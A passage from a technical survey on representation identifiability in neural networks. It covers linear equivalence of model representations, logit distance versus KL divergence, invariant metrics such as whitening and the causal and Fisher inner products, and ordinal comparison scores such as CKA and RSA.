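for every input x. The matrix AᵀA − I is symmetric and has m(m+1)/2 free entries, and each input contributes one linear equation for them. If the inputs are varied enough to supply m(m+1)/2 independent equations, the only solution is AᵀA = I, which means that A is an orthogonal map.

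In two dimensions, this takes three inputs. The map that sends (1,0) to itself and (0,1) to (0.6, 0.8) keeps both lengths at 1, although it is not a rotation. A third input at (0.71, 0.71) rules it out, because its image has length 1.26 instead of 1. In 4,096 dimensions, this takes about 8.4 million inputs. A large training corpus contains far more contexts than that, but if their states lie mostly along a few directions, the data will constrain the rest of A only weakly.

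On this argument, the output distribution of an RMSNorm model determines the cosines between its final normalised states. The second model in the three-token example could not end in an RMSNorm, since (1,−1) and (0,1) have different lengths. The result depends on measuring the states before the gains are applied. After the gains, the map from one model's states to the other's undoes the first model's gains, rotates, and then applies the second model's gains. The result also does not fix the length of the residual stream just before normalisation, which can differ between the models by a different factor for each input. A similar argument covers LayerNorm, using mean-subtracted states.

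### Linear properties that hold in all equivalent models or in none

Even without a final RMSNorm, the theorem implies that some findings about one model also hold for every other model with the same outputs. Suppose that the difference between the representations of a present-tense sentence and a past-tense sentence is parallel to the difference for another such pair. Invertible linear maps keep parallel vectors parallel, so the two differences are parallel in all of these models. These maps don't always preserve right angles, so differences that are perpendicular in one model may not be perpendicular in another.

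In *All or None*, Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues (2025) study which linear properties of next-token predictors behave in this way. They do not assume the diversity condition. Without it, the differences between token vectors may span only part of the representation space. The component of f(x) at right angles to all of these differences then never affects the difference between two logits. That component could be zero in one model and any nonlinear function of the input in another, so a linear map need not relate their full representations.

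The part of the representation that affects the logits remains identifiable up to a linear map. Nelson, Fumero and colleagues (2026) explain in *Statistical and Structural Identifiability in Representation Learning* that the result of Marconato and colleagues gives linear agreement on a subspace, which also allows comparison between models of different widths. All equivalent models share any parallel relation within that subspace, but a relation that depends on the unused component may hold in only some of them.

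### Nearly equal outputs

Real models never agree exactly, and whether nearly equal outputs imply nearly linear agreement between representations depends on how one measures the closeness of the outputs. The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which averages the difference between two models' log-probabilities, weighted by the probabilities of the first. Language models learn by minimising a loss that equals the KL divergence between data and model plus a constant.

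Nielsen and colleagues prove that the KL divergence between two models can be arbitrarily small while no linear map relates their representations. For example, the vectors g(y) of several labels might be spread around a circle of radius ρ, with the inputs of each class clustered in the direction of their label. A second model has the same clusters in a different order around the circle, and each label's vector moves with its cluster. Both models give every input the same most likely label, but they rank the other labels differently. If trucks are beside ships in one model and beside horses in the other, the second most likely label for a truck may differ. As ρ grows, both models assign so much probability to the top label that the others contribute very little to the KL divergence, while the clusters stay where they are.

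In a simulated pair of this kind, raising ρ from 3 to 18 reduced the KL divergence from 0.89 to 0.0001, but the mean canonical correlation never exceeded 0.001. When each input has one correct label, two models can therefore come arbitrarily close to the lowest possible training loss and still have representations that are not linearly related.

Ordinary training can also produce models with similar performance but different geometry. Nielsen and colleagues trained image classifiers on CIFAR-10 with two-dimensional final representations, and the clusters for some classes came out in a different order in different runs. Two of these models had test losses of 1.19 and 1.18 but a mean canonical correlation of only 0.55. The KL divergence between them was about 1.1, which is not small, so they do not demonstrate the theorem's extreme case. Two dimensions also force ten classes into something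 like a ring, where the order matters more than it might in a wide model. In a separate experiment on synthetic data, wider networks learned more similar representations.

The disagreement that the KL divergence overlooks is visible in the logits. Suppose that one model gives a token a probability of 10⁻⁶ and another gives it 10⁻⁹. Their log-probabilities differ by 6.9, but the difference adds only about six millionths to the KL divergence. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2026), in *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity*, therefore use the logit distance d, the root mean squared difference between two models' logit vectors. They first subtract the mean from each vector, because adding a constant to all logits changes nothing. They prove that

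mean canonical correlation ≥ 1 − d² / (m μ),

where μ is the m-th largest eigenvalue of the covariance matrix of one model's logits. In other words, μ is the variance of the logits along the least variable of the m directions that the representation can control. The two models need the same labels and the same number of dimensions, and μ must be positive.

The bound is useful only when d² is small compared with mμ. According to Roeder and colleagues, most of the variation in a trained network's representations tends to lie in a few dimensions, so μ may be tiny in a wide language model. The bound would then guarantee little about two such models unless their logits were almost identical. The 2026 paper also bounds a stricter measure of dissimilarity, which is zero only when linear maps relate the representations and the token vectors consistently. This second bound requires a stronger form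 of the diversity condition, in which every choice of m + 1 tokens gives an invertible L.

A small KL divergence can guarantee a small logit distance if no probability falls below some floor τ. In that case,

d² ≤ (4 (log τ)² / τ) × KL.

With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, τ cannot exceed 1/50,000, so the factor multiplying the KL divergence is at least 23 million. Even in the best case, a KL divergence of 0.0001 would guarantee only that d² is below about 2,300. The paper shows that the bound's dependence on τ cannot be improved much, so the KL divergence gives no practical guarantee about a language model's representations.

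The choice between the two measures affects distillation, in which a student model learns to imitate a teacher. On CIFAR-100, a version of the photograph set with 100 classes, students that minimised the KL divergence reached 48.0% accuracy and a mean canonical correlation of 0.52 with the teacher. Students that matched the logits reached about 49% and 0.76. On synthetic bird pictures, the KL students classified the birds well, but linear classifiers applied to their representations predicted attributes such as crest colour barely better than chance.

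These results support training a student to match its teacher's logits when the two should share the same geometry. They are weaker evidence that a small KL divergence caused the poor match, because on two of the three datasets the logit-trained students also had a smaller KL divergence from the teacher than the KL-trained students did.

### Earlier layers and the causes of the data

The theorem applies only to the last representation, because the proof relies on the logits being a linear function of it. The logits are a nonlinear function of earlier layers. Nelson and colleagues extend the theory to those layers by limiting how much the later computation may distort distances.

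F is the part of the network from the input to the chosen layer, and G is the rest. G is bi-Lipschitz with constant K if, for any two nearby representations, the distance between their outputs is at most K times and at least 1/K times the distance between the representations. If a second model, with parts F′ and G′, computes the same outputs, then G′(F′(x)) = G(F(x)), so going forward through G and back through G′ maps F(x) to F′(x). If G′ is also bi-Lipschitz with constant K, this map changes distances by a factor of at most K². When K is close to 1, the map is close to rigid, meaning a rotation or reflection followed by a shift.

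Nelson and colleagues bound the remaining error by a constant times √(K² − 1). The square root grows quickly as K rises above 1, reaching 0.14 at K = 1.01 and 0.46 at K = 1.1.

A fourfold stretch like the one in the three-point example is not a rigid map, but it does not contradict this result, because the condition on G excludes the rewritten model. If G preserved distances before the stretch, it now shrinks them fourfold along the stretched coordinate, so its constant has risen from 1 to 4. The result's relevance to real networks therefore depends largely on whether they satisfy the condition. Language models may not satisfy it, because a layer can hold information that does not affect the output, and G then collapses distances along the corresponding directions. Nelson and colleagues acknowledge that the condition is hard to test, but they argue that common regularisation methods push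 networks towards preserving distances.

They first tested the prediction on autoencoders, networks that compress an input and then reconstruct it, trained on handwritten digits. They varied how strongly the decoder distorted distances by changing the activation function. When distortion was lower, a rigid map aligned the representations from different training runs more closely. They then aligned pairs of existing models and measured the average remaining error as a share of the diameter of the representation space. For two runs of the language model Pythia-160M, the error was 0.150 after the best rigid alignment (with a free overall scale) and 0.131 after the best linear one, so allowing stretches and shears helped little. For a pair of masked autoencoders, which learn to fill in missing parts of images, the errors were 0.109 and 0.036. The linear error was about two thirds lower than the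 rigid one, which suggests that the relation between these two models was close to linear but not particularly close to rigid.

All of these results compare one learned representation with another. *Cross-Entropy Is All You Need To Invert the Data Generating Process* (2024) notes this limit in the work of Roeder and colleagues, which relates two learned representations, whereas identifiability theory usually asks whether a model recovers the factors that generated the data. Nelson and colleagues call agreement between training runs statistical identifiability and recovery of the true factors structural identifiability. The first does not guarantee the second, because two models can agree perfectly by learning the same mistake from the same data.

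Structural identifiability requires assumptions about the world as well as the model. Nelson and colleagues prove a version that assumes the true factors are statistically independent and non-Gaussian, the process that turns them into data nearly preserves distances, and the model reconstructs its inputs perfectly. Under these assumptions, independent component analysis, which searches for statistically independent axes, approximately recovers the factors, except for their order and signs. On four image datasets with known factors, this method scored 0.65 on a measure of whether each coordinate tracks a single factor, compared with 0.59 for the best of three specialised methods. Natural language has no comparable list of independent factors, and a next-token predictor does not reconstruct its input, so the theorem does not justify treating a language model's axes as the true causes of text.

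### Do small transformers differ only by a rotation?

In *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, McCann (2026) claims that independently trained transformers compute the same function in residual streams that differ by a random rotation. This would be stronger than the theorem, which covers only the final layer and allows any invertible linear map. McCann studied a two-layer transformer with 104,000 parameters that tracks nested brackets, and Pythia-70m, a language model with a residual stream of 512 coordinates. The bracket model was trained from five random seeds with shared input and output weights, and from five more with nothing shared. For Pythia-70m, nine independently trained copies are public.

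McCann ran each pair of models on the same inputs and computed the orthogonal map that brings one set of activations closest to the other (orthogonal Procrustes). He judged the fit with a sparse autoencoder, which rewrites activations as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. He trained it on one copy and applied it to another. Without the map, the autoencoder did worse than predicting the average activation in most places inside Pythia-70m. Applying the map first raised the explained variance to between 85% and 99%. In the bracket models with nothing shared, it rose from below zero to at least 96%.

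These percentages overstate how well the models match. In the bracket models with shared weights, the sparse autoencoder explained 98% to 99% of the variance after rotation, but it also explained 94% to 98% of the variance in random Gaussian noise with the same mean and covariance as the real activations. A rotation that only lines up the directions of greatest variance could therefore produce most of the score, even if the two models represented individual inputs quite differently.

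A more demanding test is whether each dictionary direction is active on the same inputs in both models. In Pythia-70m, rotation raised the average correlation from almost zero to between 0.25 and 0.44, depending on the layer. Rotation therefore accounts for a good part of the difference between the models, but far from all of it.

The design also cannot show that the relation is a rotation rather than a general linear map. Orthogonal Procrustes returns an orthogonal matrix whatever the true relation is, and McCann reports no unrestricted linear fit for comparison. He calls the rotation random because its eigenvalues are statistically indistinguishable from those of a uniformly random one. This is expected if separate runs share no axes, since rotation doesn't change the distribution of Gaussian starting weights. But where the activations hardly vary, the fitted matrix mostly reflects noise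 and would look random anyway.

One of McCann's own measurements is hard to reconcile with a random rotation. He trained a separate sparse autoencoder on each copy of Pythia-70m and found that the best-matching dictionary directions had an average cosine of 0.91 to 0.93, without any alignment. If a random rotation separated the copies, the best match among a few thousand directions in 512 dimensions should have a cosine below 0.2. One explanation worth checking is that the dictionaries might have started from the same random directions and moved little during training.

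The experiments also do not test the theorem of Roeder and colleagues very directly. The bracket model has 64 dimensions, but its outputs distinguish only 40 tokens, 9 nesting depths and 2 values for validity. This gives at most 48 independent differences, fewer than the 64 that the diversity condition requires. Pythia-70m has enough tokens, but McCann does not report how closely the outputs of the nine copies agree. He also measured the residual stream before the final normalisation, where the theorem does not determine lengths.

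Even the bracket models that behaved almost identically were not reparametrisations of one another. McCann searched for the combination of rotations, permutations and rescalings that best aligned their weights, but the largest mean squared error for any weight matrix was still at least 0.26, far above his threshold of 0.001. He also used one model to predict how much each attention head or feed-forward block matters in another, and the predictions correlated with the measured effects at only 0.52 to 0.69. A rotation can bring two models' activations close together even when the computation is divided differently among their parts.

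## Angles, lengths and the choice of metric

Lengths and cosines depend on a metric. The usual one is the Euclidean inner product uᵀv, which multiplies matching entries and adds up the results. The length of u is √(uᵀu), and the cosine of the angle between u and v is uᵀv divided by the product of their lengths. RMSNorm uses this metric because it divides by the Euclidean length. A layer that only multiplies h by weights doesn't use it, so an analyst who measures angles there has to justify choosing this metric.

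### How a linear map changes cosines

If a rewrite replaces every representation h by Dh, the Euclidean inner product of two representations becomes

(Du)ᵀ(Dv) = uᵀ(DᵀD)v = uᵀGv, with G = DᵀD,

and the new cosine is uᵀGv / √(uᵀGu · vᵀGv). The effect on angles is the same as if the vectors had stayed where they were and the metric had changed from the identity matrix to G. In the three-point example, G = diag(1,16). The second coordinate counts sixteen times as much as before, and the cosine between a and b falls from 0.89 to 2/√20 = 0.45. All cosines stay the same only if G is a multiple of the identity, which means that D is an orthogonal map times a uniform scale.

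To recover the old numbers, an analyst has to replace the metric M by D⁻ᵀMD⁻¹, the same rule as for the metric on weights, because

(Du)ᵀ (D⁻ᵀMD⁻¹) (Dv) = uᵀMv.

People who compute ordinary cosines before and after a rewrite break this rule, since they use the identity matrix both times.

### Cain's experiments

In *Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces*, Cain (2026) trained a two-layer network on Digits, a dataset of small images of handwritten digits. He recorded the hidden representations of the test images, multiplied them by an invertible matrix D and multiplied the weights of the final classifier by D⁻¹. Every predicted label stayed the same and no logit changed by more than about 0.000015, but the cosine between two images' hidden representations changed by 0.13 on average.

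Cain also listed each image's ten nearest neighbours by cosine before and after the change. The average Jaccard overlap between the two lists (the number of images on both divided by the number on at least one) was 0.72. A small convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10 gave the same overlap, although its cosines changed by only 0.05 on average. Presumably many of an image's closest neighbours have almost equal cosines, so a small shift is enough to reorder them.

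Cain reads an overlap of 0.72 as a change in roughly 28% of the neighbours, which is too high. Two lists of ten with s images in common have an overlap of s/(20 − s), so 0.72 corresponds to about 8.4 shared neighbours, or a change of 16%.

The effect grows with the condition number of D, the ratio of its largest stretch to its smallest. At a condition number of 1, the cosines don't change. At 20, the CIFAR-10 cosines changed by 0.08 on average, the overlap fell to 0.63 (about 7.7 shared neighbours), and 37% of the images had a new nearest neighbour.

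The final classifier can absorb D⁻¹, but Cain inserts D itself into the trained model. If h is the output of a nonlinear function, the earlier weights can absorb D only if it is one of the few maps that can be moved from the function's output to its input. Any other D adds a linear layer that the original architecture lacks. Cain does not name the activation function, but no common nonlinear one would allow the earlier weights to absorb a general matrix.

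This narrows Cain's conclusion that representations are defined only up to an invertible linear map. The conclusion holds for the value vectors in an attention head, for example, but not for the hidden units of a feed-forward block or the residual stream of an RMSNorm transformer. The rescalings permitted in a ReLU layer do change cosines, but Cain's averages are for general matrices and so do not measure by how much. Cain notes that residual pathways and normalisation may restrict the choice of coordinates in larger models.

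Anyone who allows extra linear layers but not nonlinear ones needs a reason beyond unchanged outputs, because an invertible nonlinear layer followed by its inverse also leaves the outputs unchanged. If such pairs were allowed, linear relations such as b = 2a + c would be arbitrary too.

The experiments are still useful as a test of sensitivity. Analysts often rescale or whiten activations before comparing them, and Cain's numbers indicate how much this can change a list of nearest neighbours.

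### The dispute over cosine similarity

In recommender systems, coordinates can be stretched without adding a layer. *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?* (Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus, 2024) studies models that learn one vector for each user and one for each item, such as a film, and predict a user's interest in an item from the inner product of the two vectors. A matrix X records which users chose which items, and training fits matrices A and B so that XABᵀ is close to X. The rows of XA are the user vectors, and the rows of B are the item vectors. Practitioners then often use the cosine between two item vectors to measure how similar the items are.

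Whether that cosine is well defined depends on the penalty that training uses to keep the numbers small. One common penalty is λ‖ABᵀ‖², a constant times the sum of the squared entries of the product. For any invertible diagonal matrix D,

(AD)(BD⁻¹)ᵀ = ABᵀ,

so neither the predictions nor the penalty changes, and every D gives an equally good solution. The item cosines, however, depend on D. If the vectors have as many dimensions as there are items, one choice of D makes the cosine between every two different items exactly zero, so each item is similar only to itself. Other choices give quite different values.

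Another common penalty, λ(‖XA‖² + ‖B‖²), applies to the user vectors and the item vectors separately and leaves only rotations free. If a, b and c in the three-point example are films and the readout weights are one viewer, the squares of all these numbers add up to 9 before the rewrite and about 38 afterwards, so the two versions make the same predictions but no longer have the same penalty. The cosines are then unique, but a sum of squares has no obvious connection with what two films have in common, and Steck and colleagues leave open whether these cosines are the best measure of similarity in meaning.

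They illustrated the problem with 20,000 simulated users and 1,000 items in five known clusters. The same data gave visibly different patterns of item cosines under three moderate choices of D and under the other penalty. They expect similar or worse problems in deep networks, where dropout acts like the penalty on the product and weight decay like the separate penalties. This is a conjecture, because their derivations and experiments cover only linear models. Their proposed remedies include training directly on cosine similarity and comparing users by their predicted scores XABᵀ, which do not depend on D.

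Bouhsine (2026), in *In Defense of Cosine Similarity*, replies that the problem comes from the training objective, not the cosine. If training forces every item vector to have length 1, multiplying the vectors by D⁻¹ generally changes their lengths, so the rescaled solution is not permitted. Normalising the vectors after training does not help, because the direction of D⁻¹b still depends on D.

Bouhsine's proof that the constraint excludes every D other than the identity has a gap, because he overlooks that stretching a vector along one axis and shrinking it along another can leave its length unchanged. For example, the item vectors (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71) both have length 1 and are at right angles. Multiplying the first coordinate by 1.22 and the second by 0.71 gives (0.87, 0.5) and (0.87, −0.5), which still have length 1, but the angle between them is now 60°.

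With enough items in varied directions, no such cancellation is possible. Ruling out every diagonal D in k dimensions takes at least k items. But the predictions also stay the same when any invertible linear map is applied to the items and undone in the user vectors. Ruling out all of these maps except rotations and reflections takes k(k+1)/2 items, by the argument given earlier for a final RMSNorm. The simulation by Steck and colleagues has 50 dimensions, so it would need 1,275 items. It has 1,000, so unit length alone would not fix the angles between the items.

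The reply applies to models that normalise their vectors inside the training loss. Bouhsine's examples include the sentence-transformers library, CLIP, which matches pictures with captions, and SimCLR, which trains an image model to recognise two altered copies of the same picture. The argument is strongest for SimCLR, because its loss contains the cosine between two images. CLIP's loss contains only cosines between an image and a caption, so it determines the cosine between two images only indirectly. Bouhsine concedes that the warning by Steck and colleagues holds for recommenders trained on plain inner products and for any vectors normalised only after training.

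The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest, because Steck and colleagues had already recommended training on cosines. Bouhsine also claims that the cosines from sentence-transformers reflect genuine semantic relationships, but his proof concerns their uniqueness, which doesn't establish that they measure meaning well.

### Whitening

When a representation is determined only up to an invertible linear map D, an analyst can look for a metric matrix M that becomes D⁻ᵀMD⁻¹ when recomputed from the reparametrised model. All lengths and cosines under such a metric are invariant.

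The simplest example uses the uncentred second-moment matrix Σ, which is the average of hhᵀ over a sample of inputs. Replacing h by Dh turns Σ into DΣDᵀ and Σ⁻¹ into D⁻ᵀΣ⁻¹D⁻¹, as required, so the inner product uᵀΣ⁻¹v is invariant. Computing it is equivalent to whitening the representations (multiplying them by Σ^(−1/2), which gives them the same mean square in every direction) and then taking ordinary inner products. Cain proposes whitened coordinates as a standard for reporting cosines.

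For the three-point example, 3Σ has the rows (5, 2) and (2, 2) before the rewrite and the rows (5, 8) and (8, 32) afterwards. With the inverse of Σ as the metric, both versions give the same cosines:

| | Euclidean, before | Euclidean, after | Inverse second moment, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| cos(a, b) | 0.89 | 0.45 | 0.63 |
| cos(b, c) | 0.45 | 0.89 | 0.20 |
| cos(a, c) | 0 | 0 | −0.63 |

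These values depend on the sample. If input a occurs ten times in it instead of once, cos(a, b) becomes 0.38 and cos(b, c) becomes 0.71, so b's nearest neighbour is now c, even though the three inputs' representations haven't changed. A researcher who whitens with encyclopaedia articles and another who whitens with computer code can therefore disagree about which inputs are similar, although each uses an invariant measure.

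The sample also has to be much larger than the number of dimensions. With exactly as many linearly independent inputs as dimensions, whitening makes their representations perpendicular to one another, whatever the model has learned. Subtracting the mean first also makes the result independent of shifts, but then the same problem occurs with one more input than dimensions. For example, any three points in a plane that do not lie on one line form an equilateral triangle after centring and whitening.

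Whitening also gives directions with hardly any variation the same weight as the most variable ones. In Cain's Digits network, the eigenvalues of Σ ranged from 0.015 to 36.6, so whitening stretched the least variable direction about 49 times as much as the most variable one. If the least variable directions contain mostly noise, much of the whitened cosine is noise too.

### The causal inner product

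A language model's vocabulary can replace the sample. In *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, Park, Choe and Veitch (2023) study the final representation of a context and the token vectors g(y). They treat a concept as a two-valued property, such as male–female, that is the only difference between paired words like "king" and "queen". If the token vectors of all such pairs differ in the same direction, that direction represents the concept.

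Two concepts are causally separable if each can vary without the other. Male–female and English–French are separable, because "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" cover all four combinations. English–French and English–Russian are not. Park and colleagues call an inner product causal if every pair of separable concepts is at right angles under it.

Finding one directly would require the directions of a very large number of concepts, so they add an assumption. If someone draws a word uniformly from the vocabulary, its value on one concept should be uncorrelated with its value on a separable one. Learning that a random word is French, for instance, reveals little about whether it refers to a man or a woman. Given as many mutually separable concepts as there are dimensions, this assumption determines the inner product except for one positive factor per concept. Park and colleagues have no principle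 for choosing these factors and set them all to 1. The result is

⟨g, g′⟩ = gᵀC⁻¹g′,

where C is the covariance matrix of the token vectors over the vocabulary. As *When Language Representations Interact* (2026) notes in applying this formula, it amounts to whitening the token vectors.

If a rewrite turns h into Dh, the token vectors have to become D⁻ᵀg for the logits to stay the same. C then becomes D⁻ᵀCD⁻¹, and the factors of D cancel in gᵀC⁻¹g′. The corresponding inner product for contexts, uᵀCv, is invariant for the same reason. uᵀCu is the variance, over the vocabulary, of the amounts that u adds to the logits.

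Park and colleagues tested the formula on 27 concepts in LLaMA-2, including verb forms, plurals and pairs of languages. For every concept except thing–part, the word pairs lined up with a common direction much better than random pairs did. The directions for most pairs of concepts were nearly perpendicular under the causal inner product, but those for related concepts, such as the language pairs, were not.

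The near-right angles are weak evidence that the metric captures meaning. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, a critique of this paper and its sequel, applied the same whitening to Gemma-2B. Words for joy were nearly perpendicular to the direction for sadness, although one would expect opposites to point in opposite directions. Invented categories of unrelated words, such as "toaster", "penguin" and "cactus", also gave near-right angles, as did categories built from a random, untrained unembedding matrix. In d dimensions, the cosine between two random vectors is typically about 1/√d in size, or 0.016 for a width of 4,096, so even random vectors are usually nearly perpendicular.

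The larger cosines between related concepts are more informative, but some have a trivial cause. French–German and French–Spanish both subtract the vectors of French words. If both lists contained the same French words, even random token vectors would give a cosine of about 0.5.

None of this affects the invariance of the causal inner product, which follows from algebra. The remaining choices are the factor for each concept, the vocabulary and how to weight its tokens. Park and colleagues deliberately weight all tokens equally, from common words to rare fragments, because real text contains accidental correlations between separable concepts. They do not address intermediate layers. According to the critique, the method also covers only concepts that single-token pairs can express, which excludes sycophancy and truthfulness.

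Park and colleagues motivate their metric by noting that the softmax formula determines representations only up to an invertible linear map. However, LLaMA-2 ends with an RMSNorm, so by the earlier argument the Euclidean cosines between its final normalised states should not be arbitrary either. According to *Sparse Shift Autoencoders for Identifying Concepts from Large Language Model Activations* (2025), Park and colleagues found that ordinary cosine similarity captures meaning in Llama models much as the causal inner product does. RMSNorm alone does not explain this agreement, because it does not make C a multiple of the identity.

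### The Fisher metric

Two representations can also count as close when the model makes nearly the same predictions from them. Mabrok (2026), in *Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models*, turns this idea into a metric with the Fisher information, a standard measure of how quickly a probability distribution changes. If h moves slightly, the log-probability of token y changes at the rate g(y) − ḡ, where ḡ is the average token vector, weighted by the model's predicted probabilities p. Averaging the products of these rates gives

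F(h) = Σ p(y) (g(y) − ḡ)(g(y) − ḡ)ᵀ = Wᵀ(diag(p) − ppᵀ)W,

where W is the unembedding matrix. For a small step δ, the KL divergence between the predictions before and after the step is approximately ½ δᵀF(h)δ. A rewrite leaves p unchanged and turns each g into D⁻ᵀg, so F(h) becomes D⁻ᵀF(h)D⁻¹, and lengths and angles are invariant.

F(h) is a covariance matrix of the token vectors, like C, but it weights tokens by their predicted probability instead of equally. Choosing between F(h) and C is therefore similar to the earlier choice between KL divergence and logit distance.

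Because p depends on h, the metric varies from point to point. If the output in the three-point example is the logit of "yes" against "no", the model gives "yes" a probability of 0.73 for input a and 0.95 for input b. The same small step is about twice as long at a as at b, because a confident prediction changes less. Two distant representations therefore have no single Fisher cosine between them. An analyst can compare directions at one point, add up small steps along a path, or average F over a sample. In the last two cases, the result depends on which path or sample the analyst chooses.

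Under the Fisher metric, a direction that doesn't affect the output has length zero. In the example, the logit is 1 at inputs a and c and at every point on the line between them, so the Fisher distance from a to c is zero. Mabrok notes that F can be degenerate and requires it to be positive along the directions in which the representations vary. In a language model with a large vocabulary, lengths of exactly zero are less likely than tiny ones, which occur wherever the model is almost certain of the next token.

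For an earlier layer, one multiplies F on both sides by the derivatives of the later layers. The analyst must also choose which outputs to include, because an early representation can affect tokens much later in the text through attention. A metric based only on the next token assigns no length to information that affects only later tokens.

### The atomic inner product

In the most recent proposal, Hu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Atoms in Neural Networks*, build a metric from the dictionary of a sparse autoencoder, whose directions they call atoms. Let Φ be the matrix whose columns are the atoms. If there are exactly as many atoms as dimensions, and one requires them to be perpendicular and to share the length c, then ΦᵀSΦ = c²I, and the only solution is

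S = c²(ΦΦᵀ)⁻¹.

The constant c cancels in every cosine. This formula is again a form of whitening, with the dictionary as the sample, so each atom counts once. Ordinary whitening gives more weight to atoms that are active often or strongly.

Real dictionaries contain many more atoms than dimensions, so the atoms cannot all be perpendicular, and Hu and colleagues require only that their inner products be small. With c set to 1, the average squared length of an atom is the number of dimensions divided by the number of atoms, for example 1/4 when there are four times as many atoms as dimensions. Small inner products may partly reflect these short lengths, so one has to divide by the lengths to see whether the angles are close to 90°.

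If the atoms become DΦ when h becomes Dh, then S becomes D⁻ᵀSD⁻¹, and the inner product is invariant. This holds when the same dictionary is carried over to the new coordinates, but it need not hold for an autoencoder trained afresh on the rewritten activations. The training loss contains the squared Euclidean reconstruction error, so a stretch changes the relative weight of errors and can lead to a different dictionary. The lengths of the atoms raise a similar problem. Doubling an atom's length and halving its coefficient describes the same representations but changes ΦΦᵀ, and a stretch does not preserve the common convention of giving every atom Euclidean length 1.

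Hu and colleagues justify the new metric by noting that applying any invertible map to h leaves the outputs unchanged if the inverse is applied before the rest of the network. This assumes an extra linear layer wherever the architecture cannot absorb the map, as in Cain's experiments. They stop at linear maps on the grounds that their account of representations as sums of atoms is itself linear.

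### Choosing among invariant metrics

| Metric | Inner product of representations u and v | Built from | Choices that remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whitening | uᵀΣ⁻¹v | Representations of sample inputs | Sample; layer; whether to subtract the mean |
| Causal | uᵀCv | Token vectors | Vocabulary and token weights; one factor per concept; defined only for the final layer |
| Fisher | uᵀF(h)v | Token vectors and predicted probabilities | Point h, path or sample; layer; which outputs count |
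| Atomic | uᵀ(ΦΦᵀ)⁻¹v | Dictionary of atoms | Dictionary size and training; lengths of the atoms; layer |

Invariant metrics can disagree with one another, so invariance alone does not determine which to use. In the three-point example, whitening gives a and c a cosine of −0.63, so they point in largely opposite directions, but their Fisher distance is zero. Both results hold in every linear coordinate system. They differ because whitening measures the inputs relative to the spread of the sample, while the Fisher metric compares the model's predictions for them.

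The choice of metric must therefore depend on the purpose of the measurement. The Fisher metric suits questions about whether two inputs lead the model to similar next predictions, but it would miss a difference that the model represents but does not currently use. Whitening can register such a difference, but it also amplifies noise. In the residual stream of an RMSNorm transformer with the gains absorbed, the Euclidean metric already passes the test of invariance, so the only reason to use another metric there is what it measures. A cosine published under any of these other metrics should come with the sample, vocabulary or dictionary used to define the metric, since nobody can reproduce the number without it.

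## Order, neighbours and other relations between inputs

As the three-point example showed, an invertible linear map can change an input's nearest neighbour. Separately trained models might still rank inputs in similar ways, because the stretches training produces are not arbitrary. This is an empirical question on which researchers have disagreed since 2024.

### From neighbour sets to exact distances

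Part of the disagreement comes from comparing different relations. *From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) orders these relations by strength. In the table, two models that agree exactly on one row also agree on every row above it.

| Relation between inputs | What two models can still disagree about | Score that depends only on this relation |
|---|---|---|
| The k nearest neighbours of each input | Order within the neighbourhood and outside it | mKNN |
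| Ranking of all other inputs by distance from each input | Which of two distances is longer when they share no input | |
| Order of all distances | How much longer one distance is than another | RSA with rank correlation |
| Squared distances, up to a factor and an added constant | The factor and the constant | Pearson correlation of squared distances |
| Squared distances, up to a factor | Overall scale | CKA |
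| Exact distances | Rotations, reflections and shifts | |

Rotation and uniform scaling preserve every row except the last. An uneven stretch can change all of them.

The minimum spanning tree is the set of links that connects all inputs with the smallest total length. Kruskal's algorithm builds it by going through the pairs from shortest to longest and adding a link whenever it joins two groups that are not yet connected. The order of all distances therefore determines the tree, but each input's ranking of the others by distance does not. Suppose four inputs lie near the corners of a wide rectangle. The tree contains the two short sides and the shorter of the two long sides. If the long sides are almost equal, a small shift can change which one is in the tree without changing any input's ranking of the other three.

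The scores in the last column work as follows. mKNN takes each input's k nearest neighbours in both models, counts how many are on both lists, divides by k and averages over inputs. For CKA, let K_A be the matrix of inner products between all pairs of representations in model A, and let K̄_A be the same matrix after subtracting the mean representation. CKA treats the two centred matrices as long vectors and takes their cosine:

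CKA = ⟨K̄_A, K̄_B⟩ / (‖K̄_A‖ ‖K̄_B‖).

Representational similarity analysis (RSA), a method from neuroscience, lists the distances between all pairs of inputs in each of two models and correlates the two lists. With Spearman's rank correlation, only the order of the distances matters.

In the three-point example, we scale all vectors to length 1 and compare the representations before and after the rewrite. Only b's nearest neighbour changes, so mKNN with k = 1 is 2/3. The spanning tree links a to b and b to c in both versions, so its overlap is 1. RSA is 0.5 and CKA is 0.77, although CKA depends on a stronger relation. The table ranks conditions for exact agreement, so a score further down need not be lower.

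### How much geometry the order contains

For some data, the order of all the distances between points gives almost as much information as the distances themselves. Kleindessner and Luxburg (2014), in *Uniqueness of Ordinal Embedding*, proved a conjecture from the 1960s about points in d-dimensional space. If there are enough points, someone who knows which of any two pairs is closer together can approximately reconstruct the whole set, up to rotation, reflection, shift and uniform scale.

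Points spread densely along a line show why. The midpoint is equally far from both ends, so comparing distances locates it to within the spacing of the points. The same procedure then finds the midpoint of each half, and so on, until every position is known to about that accuracy. Each comparison is between two distances from the same point, so the rankings from each input are enough here. *Some Theory for Ordinal Embedding* (Arias-Castro, 2015) derives rates of convergence for comparisons of this kind and for comparisons between any two distances, and covers settings where only local comparisons are available. *Finite Sample Prediction and Recovery Bounds for Ordinal Embedding* (Jain, Jamieson and Nowak, 2016) analyses comparisons that are each wrong with some probability, as human judgements of similarity often are.

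When data densely fill a low-dimensional region, stretching it unevenly must change the order of some distances. In that case, two models that agreed on the order of all distances would also agree on angles and ratios of distances.

The experiments on neural networks are far from this situation, because they typically use about 1,000 inputs, while a language model's representations may have several thousand dimensions. In at least m − 1 dimensions, the distances between m points can be in any order while all being almost equal, so their order constrains their values very little.

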